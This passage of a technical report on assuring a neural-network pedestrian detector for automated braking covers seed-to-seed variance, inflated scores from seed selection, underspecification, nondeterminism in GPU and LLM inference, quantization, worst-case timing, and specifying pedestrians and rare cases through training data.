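| 101 layers, flowers | 81.0% | 1.78 | 1.23 |

The first two rows are consistent with Jordan's account. In the other three, some seeds produced networks that really were worse. Jordan names unstable training as one of two exceptions to the account. When Jordan adapted the language model BERT-large to a small new task, the true standard deviation was an estimated 2.08 points, against 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that its own training process is stable, but it can check by training several networks and comparing the spread with the ceiling.

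### Choosing the best seed

A developer who trains 100 detectors and keeps the one with the best test score will report a score higher than the detector's true accuracy. Each score is the network's true accuracy plus some luck, and picking the highest favours networks whose scores were raised by luck.

A detector with a true error rate of 1% makes 100 mistakes on average on a test set of 10,000 images. For two-class problems with calibrated networks, Jordan derives a variance in the error rate of about e/2n, where e is the error rate and n is the number of test images. This gives a standard deviation of about 7 mistakes. The best of 100 networks will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations ahead, with around 82 mistakes. A developer who selects that network will report an error rate of 0.82%, but its error rate on the road will still be about 1%. It would therefore pass a test for a maximum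 error rate of 0.9% without meeting that requirement on the road.

The remedy is to choose the seed using one set of images and report the result on a separate set. SMIRK's rule that verification data must not influence training in any way would have to cover the choice of seed too. Where training is unstable, trying several seeds can produce a better network, but the best score is still inflated, and the chosen network needs testing on new images.

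### One network and a rare hazard

Jordan's argument concerns average accuracy, which is a poor guide to rare cases. Suppose a person lying on the road appears in 300 of every million frames. A detector that misses all 300 and an otherwise identical one that misses none differ in accuracy by 0.03 percentage points. That is slightly less than the standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points that Jordan counts as practically no difference.

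Such a complete failure would be unlikely if errors were independent, as they perhaps are on CIFAR-10, where the test images are mostly unrelated photographs. But successive video frames show the same person in nearly the same pose, so a network that misses the person in one frame is likely to miss them in the next. Evidence also suggests that errors can concentrate in one category. According to Coakley and Gundersen, the hardware and software variation that Pham and colleagues measured changed accuracy on one class by up to 52.4%, while its effect on overall accuracy was far smaller.

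If a manufacturer trains one network without knowing anything about its seed, and every mistake is equally harmful, the expected number of accidents is nearly the same for every seed. The average is then enough to estimate it. But functional safety deals with specific hazardous events, and some mistakes are more harmful than others. The manufacturer also puts the same frozen network into every car. If that network cannot recognise a person lying on the road, every car has the same blind spot, even if other seeds would have produced networks without it.

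### Conditions that the test set leaves out

Jordan's second exception is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the true standard deviation was an estimated 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object, and Jordan did not know why.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) had already proposed an explanation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on test images from the same source as the training images. The test cannot distinguish between these networks, so which one the developer gets depends on chance. The networks may have learned different ways of solving the task that produce different answers only when conditions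 change.

A detector trained in clear daylight could learn to recognise people by the shape of their legs or by their shadows. Both methods might work on every test image, but the one that relies on shadows would fail under cloud.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that networks can give the same answer while relying on different parts of the input. The researchers trained groups of 100 networks, selected those with nearly equal accuracy, and used four methods to estimate which parts of an input most influenced each answer. As they caution, these methods give only indirect evidence of how a network works.

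D'Amour and colleagues measure the effect of changed conditions with stress tests, which use inputs chosen to differ from the training data in a specific way. They trained 50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. On the standard test, the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard test was almost useless for predicting its accuracy on the pixelated images.

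Churn also rose. Pairs of networks disagreed on 16% of the standard test images, and on 25% of those in the classes shared with ObjectNet, a collection of images of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. They disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images. A second group of networks, first trained on about 300 million other images, was more accurate and disagreed less, but its churn still rose from 9% on the standard images of the shared classes to 25% on ObjectNet.

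The fall in average accuracy is a bigger problem here than the spread. All 50 networks would fail any reasonable requirement for pixelated images. The medical cases in the same paper are closer to what a carmaker would face. The researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point of the final training stage. When they tested the networks on a type of camera that was absent from the training data, performance varied more between networks than on the standard test. Two networks had almost identical confidence patterns on the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the new camera. A carmaker that changes its camera supplier could see similar differences between its networks.

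D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. If every training photograph of a pedestrian included a zebra crossing, the most accurate networks would all learn to look for zebra crossings, and a stress test of any one of them would reveal the flaw they share. When a training process is underspecified, the networks it produces may have different weaknesses, so a stress test of one may not show how another would perform. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers need to test explicitly for every behaviour they require, unless the standard test already guarantees it. For a safety function, that means testing the network that goes into the product under the most important conditions in its operational domain.

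### A guarantee quoted from one network

Some developers go beyond testing and prove that small changes to an image cannot alter how a network classifies it. Certified robustness is the share of test images for which verification software completes such a proof, for changes of up to ε in each pixel. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) investigates how much this share depends on the seed.

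They trained ten small four-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard beginner's dataset, and another ten to detect frost in images of Mars. To make the comparison fair, they stopped training when a network reached 99.4% accuracy on digits or 84% on frost. They then ran a leading verification program on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

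| Images | ε | Average share certified | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 |

The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.057 points for the digit networks and 0.198 for the frost networks. In the most extreme case, the best and worst digit networks were 83 points apart in certified robustness, although their accuracy was nearly the same.

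Le and Cao doubt that Jordan's explanation applies here, and the results for the digits support their doubt. With 100 images and an average of 54.3%, luck could produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, far below the measured 28.9. The networks' scores on the first 50 images also correlated at 0.97 or higher with their scores on the other 50, so some networks really were much easier to certify than others. For Mars frost, most of the measured spreads were only slightly above what luck could produce, and the correlation between the two halves was as low as 0.31. Ten networks are also too few to measure a standard deviation precisely.

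The spread is a problem for research that compares methods. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers whose best reported improvements in certified robustness ranged from 2 to 10 points, and none gave a margin of uncertainty. The spread is only loosely comparable to these improvements, because Le and Cao trained their networks with ordinary methods rather than ones designed to improve robustness.

The main consequence for a safety case is that a certified figure applies to only one set of weights. A supplier that certifies 80% of its test images for one network has no basis for promising 80% for a network from the next training run, even if the two share the same code, data and accuracy.

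The supplier could train ten networks and ship the one with the highest percentage of images proved safe from small changes. Le and Cao call this unsound, because it treats the seed as a setting to tune after verification and because the advantage may not carry over to new images. Their objection is right about the percentage but does not affect the individual proofs, since a valid proof for one image remains valid however many networks the supplier tried. The percentage is also an estimate for images that nobody has checked, and choosing the highest one biases that estimate in the same way as choosing the best test score. The digit networks kept their ranking on the second 50 images, while the frost networks often did not. A low percentage is also ambiguous, because the program may have found altered images that fool the network or may have run out of time.

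## Is a finished network deterministic when it runs?

Once a network's weights *w* stop changing, the formula *f*(*x*; *w*) has exactly one value for each image *x*, just as *x*² has one value for each number. A computer only approximates that value, because it rounds during the calculation. The pedestrian detector therefore gives exactly the same output for the same image, as long as the computer rounds the same way every time. Consistent rounding is fairly easy to arrange in a car but much harder on a server that many people share.

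Engineers use "nondeterministic" for four different properties, which have different causes and remedies:

- Training is random, so two runs on the same images produce different weights.
- Execution may not be repeatable, so the same weights and the same input give different outputs on different occasions.
- Some programs sample their outputs, which means that they deliberately pick among possible answers at random.
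- Behaviour can be unpredictable even when it is repeatable, because nobody can tell what a network will do with a new image without running it.

Training adds no further randomness to a product once the developers freeze its weights. Sampling is mainly a feature of language models, which compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then pick one at random. The pedestrian detector does not sample. The software compares the detector's confidence with a fixed threshold, so a confidence of 0.9 leads to the same decision every time rather than making the car brake nine times out of ten.

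ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, states that AI outputs often have a reputation for being "non-predictable or probabilistic in nature, although the algorithm itself is deterministic". It attributes this impression to the environment. A road presents more situations than anyone can list, so it is hard to ensure that a network reacts properly to all of them, even if it always gives the same output for the same input.

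### Answers that depend on other users

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He describes giving a large language model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. Sampling was off, so the program always took the most probable token. The model still produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

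Changes in batch size caused the differences in output. A server processes the requests that arrive together as one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU divides its sums. A common explanation had been that GPU threads add their numbers in an unpredictable order, as they can in training. But running a language model normally involves no atomic additions, the operations that make the order unpredictable, and He found that a GPU could repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times with identical bits.

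*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how other users' requests can change a result. In its example, a chip with two processing units has to add a row of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, for one user. If no other requests are waiting, the chip splits the row between its units and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If three other users' rows arrive at the same time, there is enough work to give each unit whole rows, so one unit computes ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. Because of rounding, the two totals can differ in their last digits. The server is deterministic in the sense that an identical set of requests would give identical results, but no user can control what the others send.

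He's remedy was a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. A smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

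Developers soon built the idea into widely used serving software, including SGLang (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). Work in 2026 focused on the slowdown. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed in *DETENT* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because software chooses among them according to the batch. Their system fixes the few values on which that choice depends. If a fixed choice is invalid for some input, the program stops with an error instead of silently switching to another kernel.

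Zhao and colleagues keep the ordinary kernels and control the batch. Their system processes each user's prompt separately, then pads the batch with dummy entries while generating the answer, so the GPU always runs the same batch size. DeepSeek wrote two attention kernels for its V4 models, one for full loads and one for partial loads, and made both add numbers in the same order. The company calls the remaining overhead of that step negligible.

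| Method | Source | Time compared with standard software |
|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels | Thinking Machines Lab | 1.6 to 2.1 times |
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM | Xin and colleagues | 1.67 to 10.3 times per token |
| Padding to a fixed batch size | Zhao and colleagues | 1.7 times, for one generation step |
| Fixing the choice of kernel | Xin and colleagues | 1.04 to 1.17 times per token |

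The rows are only roughly comparable because the models and workloads differ. Still, server operators can now get repeatable answers without losing half the speed.

Long answers amplify the problem, because each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed token can change everything after it. Short answers can also change. When Xin and colleagues ran SGLang with its standard settings and changed only the load on the server, the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) cites an experiment on language models that make decisions, in which increasing the number of simultaneous users from one to 64 changed up to 3.2% of the answers.

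Generating a picture in a batch can change an image generator's output even when sampling is turned off. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, found that exact reruns gave bit-identical pictures for all six models they tested, but that generating a picture in a batch usually changed it. They tested one of the models both with and without sampling, and turning sampling off did not reduce the batch effect. Similarity to the picture generated alone was 0.26 with sampling and 0.23 without, on a scale where 1 means identical.

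### Why a car is easier than a server

A car's computer has no other users, and SMIRK's detector receives one camera image at a time, so its batch size is always one. This constant batch size removes the main cause of He's 80 different answers without special kernels. Every car of a given model can also have the same chip and compiled program.

In tests, small networks have made the same decisions when rerun, even on different hardware. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, ran four image classifiers and one text classifier twice on a CPU and got bit-identical outputs. Changing the batch size to 32, using a single thread, updating PyTorch or moving to a GPU changed no decisions on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. Rane compared only decisions in these further tests, so the last digits of the outputs may have changed. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) also found no changed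 labels in 128 comparisons for each of two families of text classifiers when only the device changed.

Automatic kernel selection remains a risk, but engineers can deal with it before the car leaves the factory. They usually convert the network with a tool such as NVIDIA's TensorRT. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) explains that TensorRT merges layers and picks the fastest kernels for the hardware. Converting the same weights again might produce a file with different kernels. The manufacturer should therefore convert the network once, test the resulting file, and install that file in every car.

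A network that is "frozen" for safety purposes has to include the compiled program and the type of chip as well as the weights. Developers commonly exchange trained networks in a format called ONNX, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that ONNX does not record the order of all the operations. Two programs can therefore both follow an ONNX file correctly and round differently.

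A careless design can also cause the server's problem in a car. Suppose the software crops a patch of the image around each object the radar detects and sends all the patches through the network as one batch. The batch size then depends on the traffic, so the result for one pedestrian could depend on how many parked cars are nearby. Padding every batch to a fixed number of patches would prevent this.

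### Conversion to the car's chip

The largest differences arise when engineers shrink a network to fit an embedded chip. Quantization replaces 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers (INT8), which saves memory and often time. Each weight *w* becomes an integer *q* between −128 and 127, with a shared scale *s* such that *w* ≈ *s* × *q*. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.531 becomes 27, which stands for 0.54. The network's intermediate values need scales too, and engineers usually set these by running a sample of images, called the calibration set, through the network.

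Rane converted the five networks with four common tools, following each tool's documentation. All 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit arithmetic reproduced every decision. The INT8 conversions either damaged the network badly, lowering accuracy by 84 percentage points in one case, or kept its accuracy but changed individual answers. The four image conversions that kept accuracy changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of decisions. In one of them, accuracy fell by only 0.15 points because the conversion corrected 102 mistakes and introduced 114 new ones. About a hundred other images went from one wrong answer to another.

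The choice of calibration images mattered almost as much as the conversion. Two versions of that network that differed only in their 256 calibration images disagreed on 3.4% of the test images. Randomly drawn calibration images can thus affect the product after training, although the finished file behaves the same way every time.

Most of the answers that changed were near-ties. In Rane's typical example, the original network scored golden retriever at 0.14 and cocker spaniel at 0.12, and the converted network reversed the order. A detector that only distinguishes pedestrian from no pedestrian may have fewer near-ties than a classifier with 1,000 classes. But its near-ties could be the images that matter for safety, such as a person half hidden behind a van.

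*Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) tested whether the same INT8 file gives the same answers on different processors, graphics chips and specialised AI chips for embedded and automotive use. With 32-bit arithmetic, every pair of chips tested agreed on all 1,000 test images. With INT8, two chips that used the same integer kernel also agreed on all 1,000, but chips with different kernels agreed on only 958 to 965. The order of addition does not change the total, because adding integers involves no rounding. The disagreement comes from the next step, in which each kernel converts the exact total back to 8 bits and rounds in its own way.

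A carmaker might use a standard safety technique: running the same network on two different chips and treating any disagreement as a sign that one is faulty. At Shin's rates, this comparison would raise a false alarm on about 4% of images even when both chips were working correctly. Shin measured only one unit of each chip type, and the test was again a 1,000-class problem, so the rate for a real detector could be much lower.

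Conversion tools can also fail without reporting it. A Qualcomm chip in Shin's tests ignored the scales in the file, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% even though the program compiled and ran without an error. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a defect in one version of TensorRT that affected updates to a compiled network. The tool reported success, but the updated network no longer matched the original, and repeating the update with identical inputs gave clearly different results.

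Such faults are ordinary software bugs, and comparing the network's answers before and after conversion would expose them. To do this with little computation, Rane proposes checking whether any answer changes on the 200 images where the original network is least confident. This check caught all 40 image-network conversions that had altered at least 0.5% of decisions. It can flag a faulty conversion, but it does not replace testing the converted network on the target chip, because that is the network the vehicle will run.

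### Answers that arrive late

A detector can give the right answer too late, so engineers who build real-time systems look for a worst-case execution time, a limit that the computation never exceeds. Neural networks suit this well in one respect, because a typical image network does nearly the same number of multiplications and additions for every image, whether the road is empty or crowded. Most of the variation in its timing comes from the computer it runs on.

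Usually, the main processor detects a new camera image, sends the work to the GPU, waits for it to finish and passes on the result. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) list what can delay these steps, including interrupts, the operating system's scheduling of other programs and the GPU's driver software. Their system, built at NVIDIA for NVIDIA's chips, keeps the whole loop on the GPU. In a test with a camera and a display, it cut the variation in total delay from 4.83 to 0.66 milliseconds, and the part due to software from 1.70 to 0.01 milliseconds.

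Competition for the same chip can cause much longer delays. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that an image classifier on the main processor slowed from 14.5 to 73.7 milliseconds when other programs kept that processor 75% busy. A version on the GPU stayed near 10.6 milliseconds. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 kilometres per hour, a vehicle travels a little over a metre in the extra 59 milliseconds. The classifier's accuracy did not drop, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the delay.

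Using a GPU does not guarantee that a network meets its deadlines either, if several networks share it. Martín and colleagues ran two networks at once and counted how often one of them missed its deadline. On a large data-centre GPU, dividing the hardware into separate partitions prevented most misses. On the Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer, the two networks together pushed power consumption close to the 20-watt limit, and the clock speed at times dropped to about half. On a more powerful model from the same family, the network hardly missed a deadline. Such sharing is realistic because ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests having several different networks vote on the answer, and they would compete for time if they ran on one GPU.

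Martín and colleagues set their deadlines by experiment. They raised the rate of images until a network fell behind, then used three series of 1,000 images to check the highest rate that worked. This is a sensible way to compare hardware, but meeting the deadline on 3,000 images does not establish a worst case. The test could easily miss a delay that occurs once in 10,000 images. At SMIRK's ten images per second, such a delay would occur about every 17 minutes.

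SAFEXPLAIN treated timing as a separate task for this reason. According to CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, by March 2024 the project had analysed and configured the NVIDIA Orin platform as a basis for real-time guarantees, but had not yet provided them. Its planned probabilistic analysis would give a time that the computation has only a very small probability of exceeding. That is weaker than a strict limit but resembles the failure rates engineers already accept for hardware. Late answers are also easier to detect than wrong ones, because a simple timer is enough.

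### Repeatable and still wrong

If a manufacturer solves all these problems, every car computes the same bits for the same image and does so on time. A test result for a stored image then holds for the whole fleet, except for cars with a hardware fault. After an accident, investigators can replay the recorded images and see exactly what the network computed. But the network can still give wrong answers, and every car will repeat them.

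Repeatability also doesn't guarantee that a network will detect the same pedestrian in a slightly different image. Suppose the detector's threshold is 0.5 and it detects a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.501. Making one pixel slightly darker might lower the confidence to 0.499, and the detector would no longer report the pedestrian. Each version of the image would still produce the same result every time.

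ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes input changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give a completely different answer, and stickers on real objects that have a similar effect. An attacker usually has to calculate such changes carefully, and these networks generally tolerate random noise well. But the technical report still lists input noise as a possible cause of a significant change in output.

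Outside the laboratory, a network almost never receives the same image twice. Camera noise alone makes two successive frames of a motionless person differ in many pixels. If the detector's score is close to the detection threshold, it may therefore report a pedestrian in one frame, nothing in the next and a pedestrian again in the third. The frozen network could have given only one answer for each frame, but the changes look random to the driver, and engineers may find it useful to describe them with probabilities.

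## What is lost when behaviour comes from data and not from a specification?

A frozen network can repeat its answers exactly, but an assessor also needs to know which answers are right. Hand-written software has a specification that lists them as separate requirements, whereas a pedestrian detector has labelled images and a loss function. Engineers therefore cannot trace a particular behaviour to a requirement, and when they add images to reduce one hazard, they may change how the network responds to another.

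### Images and a loss in place of requirements

According to ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition), the choice of training data and the loss together replace the specification of behaviour, so "there are no individual specification statements". *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues) similarly states that training sets "implicitly specify the intended functionalities".

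A low loss shows only that the network's answers match the labels on the training images, whichever features it uses to get them. Every image also counts equally in the average loss. Suppose ten images in a million show a person lying on the road, and the network gives the correct label a confidence of 0.1 on each. Each image has a loss of 2.3, but together they add 0.000023 to the average. Even if a large network gets these ten right, it may have memorised them.

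A standard loss also ignores severity, as Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out. Mistaking a person for road surface is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Developers can correct for this by multiplying the loss on each image by a factor *c* that reflects the harm a mistake would do:

L(w) = (1/N) · Σ cᵢ · ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

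If *c* were set to 1,000 for the ten images, they would add 0.023 instead of 0.000023. The factors are a partial specification, because somebody has decided how much each mistake matters and can defend the decision, but they don't describe what a person lying on the road looks like.

Unlike the program that calculates time to collision, a trained network has no lines of code that a reviewer can match to individual requirements. Each training step adjusts nearly every weight using all the images in the mini-batch, so the final weights combine the effects of all the training images. An assessor can still trace a requirement to the images that developers gathered for it and to the tests they ran afterwards. But engineers generally cannot show which weights handle wheelchair users, or whether the images of wheelchair users had the intended effect.

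### Who counts as a pedestrian?

The requirement "detect all pedestrians" does not define a pedestrian, so the people who label the images have to decide who counts as one. KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes, has one class for pedestrians and another for people sitting. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, relabelled its pedestrians by asking 11 people whether each object was a real human and 11 whether the person was standing, walking or running. They then multiplied the two shares of yes answers. Someone in a wheelchair would presumably score close to 1 on the first question and close to 0 on the second, and so would not count as a pedestrian.

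The older Caltech collection uses a broader definition of "pedestrian". *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that the collection includes a seated person and even somebody walking through an enclosed corridor above the street. Detectors trained on the two collections would learn different definitions of "pedestrian", even if both projects had the same requirement to "detect all pedestrians".

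A team could settle the definition by stating that it includes wheelchair users. But *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) explains that wheelchairs differ in frame, propulsion and appearance, and that bags or other accessories can hide parts of them. Existing datasets record only that a wheelchair is present, so a developer can count the wheelchairs in a dataset but cannot easily check whether they are all manual.

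Children in costume are harder to specify, because nobody can list every costume. A ghost under a sheet has no visible legs, and a cardboard robot has no human outline. The closest evidence from real cars concerns reflective clothing. In tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, reflective strips made some emergency braking systems perform worse, according to Automotive Dive. In night tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, the effects ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. Tests on finished cars cannot show whether the training images lacked such clothing or whether the reflections interfered with the sensors.

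Engineers can at least measure how often detectors miss people who are partly hidden. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. A person whose legs are hidden behind a parked car is therefore particularly hard to detect.

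A detector cannot be required to find every person, because no camera can see someone who is completely hidden. A team could instead specify which parts of the body must be visible before the detector has to respond. But if the team sets that limit where the detector already performs well, the requirement may exclude a child stepping out between two cars, one of the people who most need emergency braking.

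### How far a specification of the data can go

In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) propose treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. In their illustrative example, 40% of the test images show fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. Each condition has its own targets, such as recognising 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% at night. A reviewer could check a specification like this by counting images before anyone trains a network.

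ISO/IEC TR 5469 links the data to the hazard analysis through four questions, which apply to wheelchair users as follows:

- Does the collection contain wheelchair users at all?
- Does it cover reasonable variations, such as powered chairs, rear views and dusk?
- Are there enough varied examples of each?
- Do the detector's answers stay the same under changes that a person would regard as unimportant, such as a different coat?

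The first difficulty is the number of combinations. Ten attributes with four values each give 1,048,576 combinations, so a million images could not include one of each. A team can instead require every pair of values from different attributes to occur together, which leaves only 720 pairs to cover. But this could miss a failure that occurs only when three attributes combine, such as a powered chair seen from behind at dusk.

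Nobody can list all the relevant attributes. Abrecht and colleagues argue that engineers can describe an operational domain only coarsely, because specifying it in detail becomes impossible at the level of pixels. They recommend recording in many real situations so that unspecified details also vary. If a team staged every image from a checklist, the images would vary little beyond the listed attributes.

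*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) mentions work that bases requirements on image changes that do not impair human vision, rather than on a description of pedestrians. If people can still recognise a pedestrian in light fog, the detector must too. The tester therefore knows the correct answer for the altered image. This does not help with wheelchair users if there are no images of them to alter.

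Even a very good data specification describes only what goes into training, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that the network is not guaranteed to learn the intended behaviour from it. D'Amour and colleagues showed with 50 networks that networks trained on the same images could behave differently in new conditions.

### How flaws in the data affect the network

When a kind of object is missing from the training images, nothing in the loss limits how the network responds to it, and the response depends on what the object resembles. Abrecht and colleagues note that many datasets predate electric scooters, so a detector trained on them would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. A simple braking system might still work well despite that mistake, but a system that predicts where people will go could predict that the rider will move at walking speed.

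A few examples may not be enough either. *GA-EIRFS* (2026) reports average precision on nuScenes, a driving dataset with ten object classes. This score rises when a detector finds more of the labelled objects and raises fewer false alarms. The five rarest classes averaged 0.393 and the five most frequent 0.712. Showing the network rare objects more often during training raised the average for the rarest classes to 0.410, but that comparison used a single random seed, so run-to-run variance could account for some of the improvement.

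Results for wheelchairs can be much worse. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that an older laser-scanner detector scored 46.5 out of 100 for pedestrians and 0.5 for wheelchairs on Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. The low score does not necessarily mean that the detector missed nearly every wheelchair user, because it may have reported some as pedestrians, which would lower the wheelchair score but could still make a car brake.

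Wrong labels can train a network to make mistakes. If annotators overlook a person, the loss treats that part of the image as background and penalises the network for finding anyone there. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* and found that the original labels omitted 11.1% of visible objects in Cityscapes, a dataset of city scenes, and 41.5% in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes areas that its makers had deliberately marked as unlabelled. When the researchers counted only larger objects that annotators clearly agreed on, the omissions came to 2.4% of the original number of labels.

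Correcting KITTI's labels had a large effect on test scores. A detector trained on the original labels had an average precision of 78.5% when tested on them, but 27.3% on the corrected ones. The score of a general-purpose detector without that training rose from 29.2% to 39.4%. The first detector had apparently learned KITTI's labelling patterns as well as its objects. The original test could not reveal this because its labels had the same patterns.

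A network can also learn a misleading correlation, one that holds in the training images but not on the road. *PCICF* (2025) cites an example from ISO 21448 in which a detection algorithm ignores a skateboard because it moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. Detectors may also rely on a walking pose. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people whose legs were apart or bent.

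That result is only suggestive. The detectors also missed people with straight elbows 4.9 percentage points more often than people with bent ones, although straight elbows were three times as common in the test images, so rarity is unlikely to explain every such difference. To establish that a detector relies on posture, researchers would have to change the posture and keep the rest of the image the same.

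Distribution shift can make a network fail even if its training data were good when developers collected them. New vehicles appear, fashions change and cameras age. D'Amour and colleagues found a sharp drop in accuracy on heavily pixelated photographs, which is still the clearest measurement of this problem. Road data are harder to interpret. Automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A shortage of night images in training could contribute to this, but cameras also receive less information in the dark.

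### Ten frames in a million

Suppose a situation occurs in one of every 100,000 frames. A random sample of a million frames will contain about ten examples, and about 98% of such samples will contain between 4 and 17. If the developers train on 80% of the frames and test on the other 20%, they will have about eight examples for training and two for testing. A detector that misses this situation half the time has a one-in-four chance of getting both test frames right.

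The developers would need 100 million frames to collect 1,000 examples, which is about 116 days of continuous recording at SMIRK's ten images per second.

The calculation assumes that the developers draw frames at random from a very large amount of driving. If they record one continuous trip instead, the examples come in clusters. An encounter that lasts five seconds fills 50 frames, so a situation that fills the same share of frames overall arises only once in five million frames. A continuous recording of a million frames, about 28 hours, then has an 82% chance of containing no example. If it contains an encounter, all 50 frames probably show the same person in the same clothes.

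The same situation is common across a fleet. If it occurs once in five million frames, or 139 hours of driving, a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would encounter it about 2.2 million times a year.

The risk from a case depends on how hard it is for the network as well as how often it occurs. Abrecht and colleagues point out that some rare cases are easy for a network even if it never saw them in training. A person in an unusual hat is probably one of them. Developers usually learn which cases are hard by testing the network on them, which requires examples.

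### Collecting and simulating rare cases

Developers can search for rare cases in existing recordings instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo used an automated search to select unusual scenarios. The search picked out 6,888 miles of driving, or 0.1% of the data, and human reviewers kept about 30% of the selection. *SearchAD* (2026) offers a collection for testing such searches, with categories such as pushchairs, skateboards and toy cars. A search can find only what somebody thought to look for or what the software flags as unusual.

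Staging scenes is another option, but it can introduce new correlations. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed more than 28,000 images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes because the main driving datasets do not distinguish such people from other pedestrians. Graduate students played all the parts in one car park on one day, using three wheelchairs, and the camera was on a pole four metres high. A detector trained on these images might recognise those three wheelchairs, or associate wheelchairs with car parks, and have trouble detecting a real wheelchair user on a country road.

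Targeted collection also changes what an average score means. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people on foot and 20% of wheelchair users. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the miss rate is 10.5%. On a road where one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, it is 1.02%. A safety case needs the miss rate for each group, because 10.5% is far above the overall rate on the road, and 1.02% gives almost no sign of the danger to wheelchair users.

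Simulation provides rare and dangerous scenes without endangering anyone. A team can place a simulated person on the road in a thousand positions and repeat the test exactly, and the labels are correct because they are generated from the person's position in the simulation. *OpenLongTail* (2026) generates artificial multi-camera recordings of events such as roadworks and unusual vehicles, which developers can add to real training data.

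Simulated images introduce a new distribution shift between artificial and real images. A network might learn to recognise the smooth skin or sharp edges that a simulator draws, then do worse on camera images. Good test results in simulation might also not carry over to the road. ISO/IEC TR 5469 therefore calls for evidence that the simulation is realistic, such as measurements that compare simulated and real scenes, or a finding that people cannot tell them apart. Human judgement is weak evidence here, because a neural network may react to differences too small for people to notice. A more direct check is to recreate several hundred real scenes in the simulator and see whether the detector misses the same people in both versions.

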